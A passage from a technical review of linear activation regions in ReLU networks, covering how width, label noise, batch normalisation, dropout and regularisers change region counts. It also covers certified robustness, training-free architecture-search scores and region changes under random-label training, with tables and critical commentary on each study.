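Width can't explain differences between networks of the same size. Gamba and colleagues also trained VGG8, a plain convolutional network with eight layers, and a ResNet18 with a base width of 16, varying the labels or the data augmentation. They compared two versions of the same network path by path. The table shows the share of paths on which the first version had the higher value, averaged over three training runs.

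| Comparison | Network and dataset | Higher deviation | Higher density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% noisy labels against true labels | VGG8, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0% |
| 20% noisy labels against true labels | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 95% |
| 100% noisy labels against true labels | VGG8, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0% |
| 100% noisy labels against true labels | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% |
| No augmentation against augmentation | VGG8, CIFAR-10 | 98% | 66% |
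| No augmentation against augmentation | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 3% |
| No augmentation against augmentation | VGG8, CIFAR-100 | 100% | 38% |

Memorising noise raised the density of ResNet18 and lowered that of VGG8. In the fully connected networks of Novak and colleagues, true labels and data augmentation were both associated with fewer transitions. The ResNet18 results match this pattern for labels but not for augmentation, and the VGG8 results do not match it for labels. The 66% for VGG8 has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points across the three runs, so the result of that comparison depends on the random seed.

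The near-perfect record of absolute deviation may partly reflect differences in training. Judging by the training details, the networks with true labels seem to have had weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, while those with noisy labels had none and trained until they reached 100% training accuracy. Both differences would tend to give the networks with noisy labels larger scores, and so a larger deviation. This does not affect the experiment on width, where all the networks were trained the same way.

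Within a single trained network, density and deviation are nearly unrelated. Their rank correlation across the 1,024 paths ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, depending on the network and its training. Across all the networks, Gamba and colleagues found that deviation predicted test error better than density did, and that networks with the same density could have very different test errors.

### Many regions, nearly one function

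A network can gain regions and become less nonlinear because the affine functions in neighbouring regions can be almost the same. In a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ aⱼ relu(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), crossing the boundary of unit j changes the slope by aⱼwⱼ. If many units contribute to f, each of these changes can be small.

The slope of the tent function drops from 1 to −1 at its peak. If 100 units replace the one at the peak, each lowering the slope by 0.02, with their boundaries spread evenly between x = 0.9 and x = 1.1, the function has 103 regions instead of 4. Its peak becomes slightly rounded, and its absolute deviation between 0 and 2 drops from 1 to about 0.997.

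Gamba and colleagues conclude that neighbouring regions become more alike as networks grow past the threshold, but their measurements support this only indirectly. A fine zigzag also has many regions and a small deviation, even though its neighbouring pieces have opposite slopes. Telling the two cases apart would require comparing the affine functions of neighbouring regions.

In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) compared the affine functions that four networks trained on MNIST apply at different training images. For each image and each of the ten outputs, they computed the function's slopes and constant. They grouped these functions with K-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of clusters and represents each cluster by its average. Then they classified the test images using only the cluster averages.

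| Clusters per output | One hidden layer | Small convolutional network | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 96.0% | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 86.8% | 67.7% | 9.7% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 92.3% | 86.4% | 96.6% | 81.7% |
| 100 | 94.3% | 93.8% | 96.9% | 84.6% |
| 10,000 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 93.8% |

Almost every image lay in its own region, so the original networks used tens of thousands of different affine functions on the training set. With ten affine functions per output, Inception-v3, a deep image classifier, classified 96.6% of the test images correctly, but made almost four times as many errors as the original network. ResNet-152 started with nearly the same accuracy and lost far more of it. Among these four networks, how well the regions cluster is a poor guide to test accuracy.

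The procedure also still depends on the original network. To choose a cluster for a test image, Sattelberg and colleagues run the network on the image and pick the cluster whose average is closest to the affine function the network applies to it. That choice may use much of what the network learned. The clustering also doesn't account for where the regions are, so functions in the same cluster need not come from neighbouring regions. Sattelberg and colleagues also point out that MNIST is close to linear, which makes it an easy case.

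### A bound that includes the region count

These experiments leave open whether the number of regions has any effect of its own once the similarity of the regions is taken into account. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026) address this in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* by proving an upper bound on the generalisation gap that explicitly includes the number of regions.

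Their argument concerns stability. If replacing one noisy training label barely changes the network's predictions, the network can't have fitted the noise in that label very closely. To measure this, they use the vector g(x) of derivatives of the output with respect to the network's weights, not the pixels. Two inputs with similar vectors respond alike to any small change in the weights. If the vectors for all the training inputs form a few tight clusters, the network has few independent ways to adjust to individual labels. The effective dimension D is roughly the number of these ways. For n training points and an average training loss R, Kharel and colleagues prove that the expected gap is at most

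√(8RD / (αn)) + 2D / (αn),

where 1/α is the variance of the noise if the noise is Gaussian, and R and D are averages over the noise.

Regions enter through a bound on D. For a network with one hidden layer and no biases, g(x) is a linear function of the input within each activation region but can jump at a boundary, so each region that contains data may need a cluster of its own. For a given trained network, this leads to

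D ≤ γ⁻² [M + C·A^(2/(m+2))·λ^(−m/(m+2))].

M is the number of activation regions that contain at least one training input. A is proportional to the sum of Lᵣ^m over those regions, where Lᵣ bounds how fast g(x) can change inside region r and m is the dimension of the surface on which the data lie. A small Lᵣ means training has contracted the features within the region. λ is the strength of the penalty on the weights, and C depends only on m. γ measures how the curvature of the training objective compares with that of a model that is linear in its weights, for which γ = 1. When γ is smaller, the predictions are more sensitive to the labels and the bound is weaker.

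The theorem covers regression with squared error and a penalty on the weights. The gap is measured on new noisy labels at the same fixed inputs, so the theorem doesn't cover performance on new images. The noise must be independent and either Gaussian or from a related family of well-behaved distributions. Training must end at a proper local minimum, and the predictions must vary smoothly with the labels, without jumping from one minimum to another. Kharel and colleagues give an example in which such jumps make the effective dimension zero even though the predictions differ widely.

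They tested this last condition on a network with 20 hidden units by gradually changing one label at a time. The predictions changed as their formula requires in 13 of 24 trials, and the network appeared to be at a true minimum in only seven of those. An appendix extends the region bound to deeper networks with biases, but all their experiments use one hidden layer.

In the experiment on region counts, a network with 512 hidden units and 51,712 parameters learned smooth functions of 2,048 points on a four-dimensional surface. The number of regions the data occupied, M, can't exceed the number of training points, n, so it had to be at least 25 times smaller than the number of parameters. Kharel and colleagues stress how far M fell below the parameter count, but comparing M with n is more useful. If every training input has its own region, as nearly every MNIST image did for Sattelberg and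 colleagues, M equals n and the limit on the gap stops shrinking as the training set grows.

Kharel and colleagues also put an estimate of the effective dimension into the formula for the gap and compared the resulting score with the gap measured on held-out data. In six settings, four using synthetic data and two using real data on house prices and wine quality, the median score was between 1.6 and 2.9 times the median gap. This agreement is good for a bound of this kind, but it isn't evidence about regions, because they estimated the effective dimension from the vectors g(x) without using M. The score also includes the training error and the number of training points, which affect the gap anyway.

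The count therefore has a separate term in the bound, but no experiment has isolated its effect on the gap. M also differs from the density that Gamba and colleagues measured, because M excludes empty regions. M is a convenient substitute for the number of clusters that the vectors g(x) form. When the vectors in two regions are nearly the same, one cluster can cover both, so counting the regions separately makes the bound looser than necessary.

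## Training methods that change the size and shape of regions

Changing the training method, unlike changing the width, can alter a network's regions without altering its architecture. Some standard techniques do this as a side effect. Researchers have also deliberately made the regions near the data smaller or larger, by adding a term to the training loss or restricting the weights, and then measured performance. Such an intervention is better evidence than a correlation that the regions affect performance, provided that it changes little besides the regions.

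### Similar accuracy, different regions

Zhang and Wu trained their MNIST network of three hidden layers with batch normalisation, with dropout, and with neither. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit's sum to a standard mean and spread over the current mini-batch, then applies a learned scale and shift. Dropout randomly switches off some units at each training step. They used two learning rates for each method, and all six networks had test accuracies between 97.5% and 98.3%.

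The regions differed much more. Batch normalisation produced the smallest inradii, so its regions were the narrowest. Dropout mainly narrowed the regions that contain part of the decision boundary.

Zhang and Wu also measured how far a region extends from the test image inside it. For each label, they searched the region for the point where the network gives that label the highest probability. The distance from the test image to the farthest of these points roughly measures the region's extent, and the same search shows how many labels occur in the region. The table gives averages over 1,000 test images. The CIFAR-10 networks are small convolutional networks with accuracies of 68.2% (plain), 70.1% (batch normalisation) and 69.2% (dropout).

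| Measure | Dataset and learning rate | Plain | Batch normalisation | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extent | MNIST, 0.001 | 26.4 | 14.9 | 25.3 |
| Extent | MNIST, 0.0001 | 23.8 | 7.6 | 25.4 |
| Extent | CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 27.1 | 20.9 | 25.3 |
| Labels in the region | MNIST, 0.001 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| Labels in the region | MNIST, 0.0001 | 8.77 | 2.62 | 1.05 |
| Labels in the region | CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 7.81 | 9.98 | 2.90 |

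Opposite corners of the MNIST input space are 56 apart on this scale, so the plain network's regions span almost half that distance. At the lower learning rate, batch normalisation reduced their extent to a third, but accuracy rose only from 98.0% to 98.3%.

In one of the plain networks, the region around a typical test image contained nearly nine of the ten labels. Zhang and Wu take this as evidence against Hanin and Rolnick's conjecture that two inputs in the same region rarely get different labels. But their search looks for extreme points, so the other labels may occupy only remote corners of the region. Dropout removed most of these extra labels in both architectures. Batch normalisation removed many in the fully connected network but added some in the convolutional one, so smaller regions are not always less likely to contain the decision boundary.

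Batch normalisation also made the region boundaries more nearly perpendicular to each other, while dropout made them more nearly parallel. On a plane through the input space of smaller networks, many of the dropout network's region boundaries ran in similar directions and clustered around the decision boundary, while batch normalisation gave regions of more even size.

Zhang and Wu also compared the affine functions in nearby regions, which Gamba and colleagues had not done in their experiments on width. From each test image they moved a distance of up to 0.2 in 100 random directions. In every region they entered, they computed the gradient of the difference between the two highest scores and compared its direction with that in the starting region. The directions were similar in all the networks. Batch normalisation produced more regions within that distance but made the directions only slightly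 less similar, so many of the additional regions changed the function only a little.

### How batch normalisation moves the boundaries

Let u be the input to a layer and w·u + b the sum inside one of its units. With batch normalisation, the ReLU acts on

γ(w·u + b − μ)/s + β,

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the sum over the mini-batch, and γ and β are the learned scale and shift. If ū is the average of the layer's inputs over the mini-batch, then μ = w·ū + b. The bias b cancels, and the unit switches where

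w·u = w·ū − sβ/γ.

This omits a small constant that prevents division by zero. At the start of training β is 0, so every boundary in the layer passes through ū. *Batch Normalization Explained* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2022) proves that no parallel boundary has a smaller average squared distance to the mini-batch. The squared distance from u to a boundary w·u = c is proportional to (w·u − c)², so its average is smallest when c is the mean of w·u. Batch normalisation therefore pulls boundaries towards the data without using labels, even when the weights are random.

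In *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) worked out how this changes the number of regions. If n lines all pass through one point, they divide the plane into 2n regions. If the lines shift slightly, each pair crosses at its own point, and small new regions appear between the crossings. With 128 lines, the number of regions can rise from 256 to 8,257. During training, the learned values of β shift the lines. The number of regions within a window is then one, plus the number of lines that cut the window, plus the number of pairs that cross inside it.

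Qi and colleagues trained networks on three artificial datasets of 200 points in a plane and counted the regions in a square window centred on the data. The table shows averages over ten seeds.

| Dataset | Hidden layers | Without batch normalisation | With batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian Quantiles | 1 of 128 units | 2,238 | 6,552 |
| Two Moons | 1 of 128 units | 3,968 | 6,784 |
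| Random Uniform | 1 of 128 units | 2,953 | 5,830 |
| Gaussian Quantiles | 3 of 128 units | 29,351 | 161,100 |
| Two Moons | 3 of 64 units | 5,868 | 30,434 |
| Random Uniform | 5 of 32 units | 2,617 | 38,255 |

In the single-layer networks of this width, at least 95% of the difference came from additional crossings between lines inside the window, rather than from additional lines passing through it.

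These networks trained for only 400 weight updates (100 epochs on 200 points, in mini-batches of 64). At a learning rate of 0.0001, the Adam optimiser would typically move each weight by no more than about 0.04 in total. The differences in the table therefore probably come mostly from where batch normalisation places the boundaries, and only slightly from what the networks learned about the task.

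Qi and colleagues could not count regions exactly in the full input space for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (a set of small photographs). They instead measured the share of boundaries that cut a window around the average input to each of three hidden layers. For every window with a radius of at least 0.01, this share was at least as high with batch normalisation as without it. They could not test how often three or more boundaries cross inside the window, which also affects the number of regions when there are many dimensions. They therefore present it as a hypothesis that batch normalisation generally increases the number of regions in trained networks.

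### Adding boundaries near the data

Batch normalisation also makes optimisation easier in ways unrelated to regions, so its benefits are weak evidence on whether extra regions help. *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (Wei, Qi and Shen, 2026) tests this more directly by encouraging extra regions with a penalty on each unit's pre-activation, the sum z that enters its ReLU.

If z has slope a within a region formed by the earlier layers, the distance from an input x to the unit's boundary is

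|z(x)| / ‖a‖,

as long as the nearest point of the boundary lies in the same region. If z(x) = 0.3 and ‖a‖ = 2, for instance, the boundary is 0.15 away.

By their first theorem, a small convex neighbourhood of a data point contains at least I + 1 regions if the boundaries of I units cross it, provided that no boundary is redundant and each unit's pre-activation changes sign at its boundary. By the second, a unit's boundary crosses the neighbourhood if |z(x)| is smaller than ‖a‖ times the distance that the neighbourhood extends from x in both directions along a. In the example, the boundary would cross any ball around x with a radius above 0.15. Together, the theorems show that sufficiently small pre-activations guarantee additional regions near the data if the slopes stay the same.

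That condition is needed because the penalty can also fall without any boundary moving. Halving a unit's weights and bias halves both z and a, which leaves the distance at 0.15. Wei and colleagues therefore checked the distances in one of their small networks and found that the boundaries had moved closer to the data.

For each layer, the penalty is the length of the vector of pre-activations divided by its number of entries, averaged over the mini-batch. Early layers get more weight, and the whole term falls linearly to zero during training. The main small-scale experiment used 500 points in a square, divided into two classes. The team trained a plain network and one with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, each with and without batch normalisation. With the penalty, all four networks had more regions (counted exactly), their classification loss fell faster, and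 their test accuracy was higher for most of training.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Wei and colleagues applied the penalty to VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Early in training, all four had higher validation accuracy than without the penalty. By the end, their accuracy was about the same as without it or slightly higher. Final accuracy was lower when the team kept the penalty at full strength throughout training than when they gradually reduced it.

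Additional regions may not have caused the early advantage on ImageNet. Wei and colleagues did not count regions in these networks. ViT-B/16 showed the same early advantage, although it is a transformer with smooth activation functions and so has no linear regions in the exact sense. They do not attribute its result to regions, and whatever explains it might also explain the other networks' results.

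The penalty was also very small. If pre-activations in ResNet-18 have a typical size of about one, the published formula and settings give a total penalty of roughly 0.0001 at the start of training, while the classification loss of an untrained network with 1,000 classes is about 6.9. Such a small term seems unlikely to rearrange the regions noticeably, unless the code scales it differently.

### Fixing the number of regions in advance

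Milkert and colleagues restrict the weights of their networks so that every layer folds its input. Each layer computes a triangle function, which rises from 0 to a peak of 1 and falls back to 0. Stacking these layers produces triangular waves, and each added layer doubles the number of linear pieces in the wave. The network's output is a weighted sum of the waves from all its layers. The first phase of training changes only the positions of the peaks and the scales of the waves, so no region can disappear. The second phase trains all the weights without these restrictions.

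This experiment tested generalisation directly by training networks with five hidden layers of four units on four smooth curves, using ten points from each. On ten new points between the training points, the best constrained networks had errors 3 to 43 times smaller than the best ordinary ones. The constrained networks started with 32 regions, more than three times the number of training points, so having more regions than data points did not by itself cause overfitting.

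The number of regions doesn't explain the whole improvement. Milkert and colleagues also used the peaks to set the scale of each wave, using a rule that would give an infinitely deep network a continuous slope. Networks with and without this rule started from the same weights and had the same number of regions in the first phase. After training on 500 points of the curve tanh(3x), the average squared error was 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ with the rule and 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ without it. For x³, the rule reduced the average error by a factor of about 19. Pieces that join smoothly suit a smooth target better than the same number of pieces forming a jagged curve.

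The benefit did not carry over to image classification. When Milkert and colleagues replaced the final layers of VGG-16 with their construction and retrained them on ImageNet, accuracy was higher early on but about the same at the end. The early advantage is hard to interpret because the two versions used learning rates that differed by a factor of ten. They suggest that very precise decision boundaries may not be critical for this kind of task.

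### Enlarging the regions around data points

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) made the opposite change in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*. They wanted to certify robustness, which means proving that no perturbation within a fixed bound can change an image's predicted label.

For an image x, let d_B be the distance to the nearest boundary of its linear region, and d_D the distance at which the region's affine function would give a different label. If d_D is smaller, the label changes inside the region, and d_D is the exact distance to the decision boundary. If d_B is smaller, the label can't change within the region at that distance, so d_B is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. For the tent function with its threshold at 0.5, the point x = 0.6 is 0.1 from the decision boundary and 0.4 from the region boundary, so the calculation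 gives the exact distance, 0.1. The point x = 0.8 is 0.3 from the decision boundary but only 0.2 from the region boundary, so the calculation guarantees only 0.2.

Croce and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss that pushes both distances up:

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D).

The constants γ_B and γ_D are target distances beyond which the penalty is zero. The distance d_D counts as negative for a misclassified image. In practice, the penalty acts on several of the nearest boundaries at once. On a plane through three MNIST images, a network trained this way had visibly larger regions.

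The next table shows results for convolutional networks when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on MNIST or 2/255 on CIFAR-10. "Found" is the share of test images that the network misclassified, either unaltered or after an attack. "Possible" also includes images for which the verification programs could not rule out a successful attack, so the true robust error lies between the two. Adversarial training means training on attacked images.

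| Training | MNIST test error | Found | Possible | CIFAR-10 test error | Found | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.9% | 74.0% | 100% | 24.6% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 0.8% | 3.0% | 100% | 27.0% | 52.5% | 88.5% |
| Penalty | 1.7% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 34.6% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| Penalty and adversarial | 1.2% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 35.4% | 47.9% | 54.2% |

The penalty made networks provably more robust than plain training did, but it also raised their ordinary test error. Its advantage over adversarial training is mainly in what can be proved. On MNIST, attacks found slightly fewer errors after adversarial training alone than after any training with the penalty, but the programs could not certify any images for the network trained only adversarially.

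Large regions make verification easier because a unit that keeps the same state throughout the allowed perturbations acts as an affine function. One of the programs has to consider both states of every unit that might switch, which can take exponentially long. It took almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 images for a plainly trained MNIST network and certified 1% of them. For networks trained with the penalty, it took 35 to 79 minutes and certified at least 99.3%.

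The penalty has two terms, and the one for the decision boundary could be responsible for the gain in robustness, so Croce and colleagues also trained networks with that term alone. They compared the average straight-line size of the smallest perturbation that changes a label. Each range below runs from a proven minimum to the value found by an attack.

| Dataset | Hidden layers | Both terms | Decision-boundary term only |
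|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.69 to 1.69 | 0.35 to 1.69 |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.48 to 1.48 | 0.20 to 1.62 |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 0.69 to 0.69 | 0.48 to 0.63 |
| Traffic signs | 10 | 0.64 to 0.67 | 0.12 to 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.50 to 0.85 | 0.31 to 1.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.68 to 1.18 | 0.13 to 1.15 |

The region term raised the proven minimum every time. The ranges overlap in every case except the traffic signs, so that is the only case where the networks certainly became more robust on average and not just easier to verify. Ordinary test error was 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points higher with both terms in five of the six comparisons.

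### Why opposite changes can both help

Region seeding is meant to reduce the distance |z(x)|/‖a‖ from a data point to a unit's boundary, while the penalty of Croce and colleagues is meant to increase it. Region seeding sped up early learning and left final accuracy almost unchanged. Larger regions improved certified robustness and usually made ordinary accuracy slightly worse. The reported benefits do not contradict each other, because none of these experiments shows that more regions and larger regions both improve the same measure on the same task.

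The two penalties also differ in timing. Region seeding is strongest at the start of training, before the network has found a useful function. Final accuracy is lower when the penalty is held constant, which suggests that keeping boundaries close to the data eventually does harm. A certificate depends only on the finished network. A network could in principle benefit from many nearby boundaries at first and fewer later, though nobody has reported combining the two penalties in this way.

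A network can also have many region boundaries near an image while its decision boundary is far away, because crossing most region boundaries does not change the label. Balestriero and Baraniuk argue that batch normalisation produces both effects. It moves region boundaries towards the data. It also shifts all the boundaries, including the decision boundary, slightly at random during training, because the mean and standard deviation vary between mini-batches. These shifts would sometimes put an image very close to the decision boundary on the wrong side, so training favours solutions with a wider margin. If this is right, a network with small regions can still be robust, although small regions make its robustness harder to prove.

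Each of these methods also changes something besides the regions, so its effects are hard to attribute to the regions alone. Dropout and batch normalisation alter the whole course of training, and the constrained networks of Milkert and colleagues also have smoothly joined pieces. Croce and colleagues come closest to isolating the regions, since their comparison removes only the region term. The clearest effect of that term is on what a verifier can prove. Region seeding has no comparable control. One possible control would be to start training with smaller weights and biases, which can shrink the pre-activations without moving the boundaries. If learning sped up as much as it does with region seeding, the additional regions would not be needed to explain the speedup.

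## Region counts across architectures and datasets

A network's regions also depend on its architecture and on the data it learns from, and both differ between most published studies. The largest comparisons of architectures come from neural architecture search, the automated search for a good network design. Training every candidate design takes too long, so researchers look for scores they can compute in seconds from an untrained network, such as its number of linear regions.

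### Ranking untrained designs

Chen, Gong and Wang (2021) introduced TE-NAS, a search method that uses this score, in *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours*. They tested it on NAS-Bench-201, a database of image classifiers, each built by repeating a small block with six internal connections. Each connection carries one of five operations: a 3 × 3 convolution, a 1 × 1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection that passes the data on unchanged, or nothing. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 designs. The database records the accuracy of every design after training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, a set of very small photographs in 120 classes.

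For each design, TE-NAS draws random weights, counts the distinct activation patterns that a batch of inputs produces, and averages the count over several draws. This requires no labels or training. The Kendall correlation between this count and test accuracy was 0.5. Kendall's coefficient is the share of design pairs that the two quantities rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, a value of 0.5 means that the design with more regions was more accurate in 75% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

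Here, networks with more regions had higher accuracy, whereas Novak and colleagues found fewer transitions in networks trained on true labels than in networks trained on random ones. The two results are compatible, because the label experiments compared networks of one architecture that all fitted their training data. The designs in NAS-Bench-201 have different architectures, and some can barely learn the task. One reaches only 54.3% on CIFAR-10, while the best reaches 94.4%. A score can therefore rank many pairs of designs correctly just by separating those that hardly work from the rest.

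In a follow-up, *Understanding and Accelerating Neural Architecture Search with Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics* (2021), Chen, Gong and colleagues also compared the region count with training accuracy. The count was more closely related to training accuracy than to test accuracy, so they treat it as a measure of how well a design can fit its training data. They measure generalisation with the test error of a simple predictor built from the derivatives of the untrained network. This error was more closely related to test accuracy.

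The correlation of 0.5 between region counts and test accuracy in NAS-Bench-201 could arise because region counts track how well designs fit the training data, which weakens the case for them as a predictor of generalisation. Designs there with higher training accuracy tend to have higher test accuracy too. Suppose one design reaches 90% training accuracy and 85% test accuracy, and another reaches 99% and 91%. A score that tracks only training fit would rank the second design higher and so would correlate with test accuracy, but it would contain no information about the generalisation gap, which is larger for the second design (8 percentage points against 5).

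### Comparison with network size

In the follow-up, designs in the top 10% only for region count were deeper and had more convolutions than designs that scored highly only for ease of training. Convolutions add both parameters and inputs to ReLUs, while skip connections and pooling add few or none. A high count may therefore reflect little more than the network's size.

*Revisiting Training-free NAS Metrics* (2022) ranked network designs by their number of parameters alone. On the databases NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201, this worked about as well as ranking them by region counts and similar scores, which largely tracked the number of parameters. This fits Hanin and Rolnick's finding that a network's region count before training largely reflects its size.

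Later scores use activation patterns differently. NASWOT measures how much the patterns of images in a batch overlap, and gives higher scores to designs with less overlap. *Zero-Shot Neural Network Evaluation with Sample-Wise Activation Patterns* (Peng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a limitation of plain counts. A batch of S images can produce at most S patterns, and in a large network nearly every image has its own, so most designs get the same score, S. SWAP addresses this by recording, for each unit, which images switch it on, and counting the distinct records.

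The difference is easy to see with three units and four images.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | on | on | off | off |
| Unit 2 | on | off | off | off |
| Unit 3 | on | on | off | off |

Images 3 and 4 have the same pattern, so the columns contain three distinct patterns and a plain count gives 3. The rows contain two distinct patterns, so SWAP gives 2. SWAP therefore counts the different ways the units divide the images into two groups, not the number of regions.

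*CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these scores with two measures of network size, the number of parameters and the number of arithmetic operations per input (FLOPs). The table gives Spearman rank correlations with test accuracy, averaged over the datasets or tasks in each collection. TransNAS-Bench-101 covers several visual tasks, and the NATS-Bench designs differ only in width. The TE-NAS score combines the region count with a measure of how easily the network trains.

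| Score | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-101 | TransNAS-Bench-101 | NATS-Bench, widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| FLOPs | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| TE-NAS | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| NASWOT | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| SWAP with size term | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

TE-NAS never beat the number of parameters, and NASWOT beat it only on NAS-Bench-201, by a small margin. SWAP did clearly better there, but this version multiplies the SWAP count by

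exp(−(Θ − μ)²/σ),

where Θ is the number of parameters and μ and σ are constants set for each collection. Designs whose size is far from μ get a lower score. Peng and colleagues introduced the term to control the size of the networks that a search selects, and found that it also made the correlation much stronger on several collections. Some of SWAP's advantage therefore comes from information about size. On NAS-Bench-101, Yang and colleagues could not reproduce the published correlation of 0.77 and obtained 0.40, the same as for parameters.

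The original SWAP score, without the size term, also did well in some tests. Peng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.71 for 500 language models, against 0.65 for both parameters and FLOPs. These models use smooth GELU units and have no exact linear regions, so the result supports activation patterns as a score but provides little evidence about regions. For 1,000 image classifiers, the correlation fell from 0.93 with a batch of 8 images to 0.65 with a batch of 128. In a large batch, most units probably divide the images differently from one another, so the score would be close to a count of units.

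Broader surveys found similar results. *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (Krishnakumar, White and colleagues, 2022) evaluated 13 scores on 28 combinations of designs and tasks, and NASWOT and FLOPs had the highest correlations overall. On larger datasets, *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023) found that parameter count and FLOPs did better than the other scores it tested.

A score that correlates highly with accuracy may still not help to find the best designs. In a test on NAS-Bench-201 from *ZAPS* (2026), NASWOT had the highest Spearman correlation of 13 scores, 0.775, but its 200 top-ranked designs included none of the 100 most accurate ones. Picking 200 designs at random would find about one. NASWOT can distinguish poor designs from decent ones, but in this test it did not identify the best.

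All these scores are computed on networks with random weights, so they reflect the architecture and, for some scores, its response to a batch of images, but nothing the network has learned. Two identical untrained networks have the same region count even if one will be trained on true labels and the other on random labels, and only the first will generalise. The correlations in architecture search therefore cannot show whether a trained network's regions track its generalisation.

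### More random labels, fewer regions

The dataset's effect on region counts appears only after training. In *Expressivity Saturation* (2026), Qi, Wei and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and made the task harder.

They first counted regions exactly along straight lines, layer by layer, as in the three-unit example from Serra and colleagues. A first layer of 32 units cuts a line at most 32 times, which gives at most 33 intervals. Each unit in the second layer can cut each of these intervals once, so every further layer of 32 units multiplies the number of intervals by at most 33. Three such layers allow up to 33³ = 35,937 intervals.

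Trained networks do not come close to using this capacity. Qi and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers to fit functions of one variable made of a known number of straight pieces. By the formula, a function with 16 pieces needs at least five hidden units. The smallest network that fitted one to within 0.02 everywhere, in all three training runs, had 144 hidden units. No network, including the largest with 192 units, met this standard for functions with 24 or 32 pieces.

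In the experiments on task difficulty, Qi and colleagues scattered random points in a square, gave them random labels, and trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 units on them. They made the task harder by adding points. They counted the regions in the square exactly by starting from one region and crossing into neighbouring ones until they found no new ones. The table shows averages over five seeds.

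| Points | Before training | 100 epochs | 10,000 epochs | 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,219 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 1,511 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 1,288 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,457 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 289 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 | 68 | 41 |

The final region count rose as the training set grew from 200 to 500 points, then fell with larger sets. With 10,000 points, the network lost more than 95% of its initial regions. Qi and colleagues call this fall expressivity saturation. The rise agrees with Hanin and Rolnick's experiment on the plane, in which the same architecture gained more regions when it memorised more points.

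The region count probably fell because the network could no longer memorise the labels. It has only about 2,300 parameters, far too few to store 10,000 random labels by ordinary training, and its decision regions bore little relation to the points. When a network can't memorise random labels, the best it can do is give nearly the same output everywhere, which takes few regions. The low count here therefore reflects a failure to fit the data rather than a simple solution that will generalise.

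Differences in the amount of training could also have contributed, since with mini-batches of 32 an epoch has 7 weight updates for 200 points and 313 for 10,000. But the region counts differ even after similar numbers of updates. The network trained on 200 points had 1,784 regions after about 7,000 updates, while the one trained on 10,000 points had 392 after about 9,400.

The optimiser matters more. With 5,000 points, the network had 452 regions after 10,000 epochs with Adam and 962 with plain stochastic gradient descent. Qi and colleagues regard both as collapsed, but the network trained with plain stochastic gradient descent kept more than 80% of its initial regions. The severe loss of regions may therefore be due as much to Adam as to the difficulty of the task.

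The pattern also appeared with three inputs. A network with three layers of 32 units started with about 12,657 regions in a cube. After 100 epochs, it had 12,209 when trained on 10,000 random points and 6,163 when trained on 100,000. Exact counting is too slow for realistic images, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds for them.

Tasks with a real pattern gave different results. Qi and colleagues trained networks of three widths on two artificial datasets of 1,000 points each. Two Moons has two interlocking crescents, and Gaussian Quantiles has five classes arranged in rings. The number of regions grew in every network, though not steadily, as the decision boundary took on the shape of the data. The effect of random labels on the count may therefore not hold for tasks that are hard for other reasons.

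### When the data change during training

In reinforcement learning, a network called a policy learns by trial and error. It takes in the current state of a system, such as the joint angles and speeds of a simulated robot, and outputs an action. Its actions determine which states come next, so its inputs change as it improves. Smaller regions would let a policy vary its actions more finely, so one might expect regions to accumulate along the paths that a good policy follows.

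In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) trained policies of 18 sizes, with 32 to 192 units in one to four hidden layers, on four simulated movement tasks. They joined the successive states of each run with straight lines and counted every region boundary along the path. They divided this count by the path's length and by the number of units to get a density.

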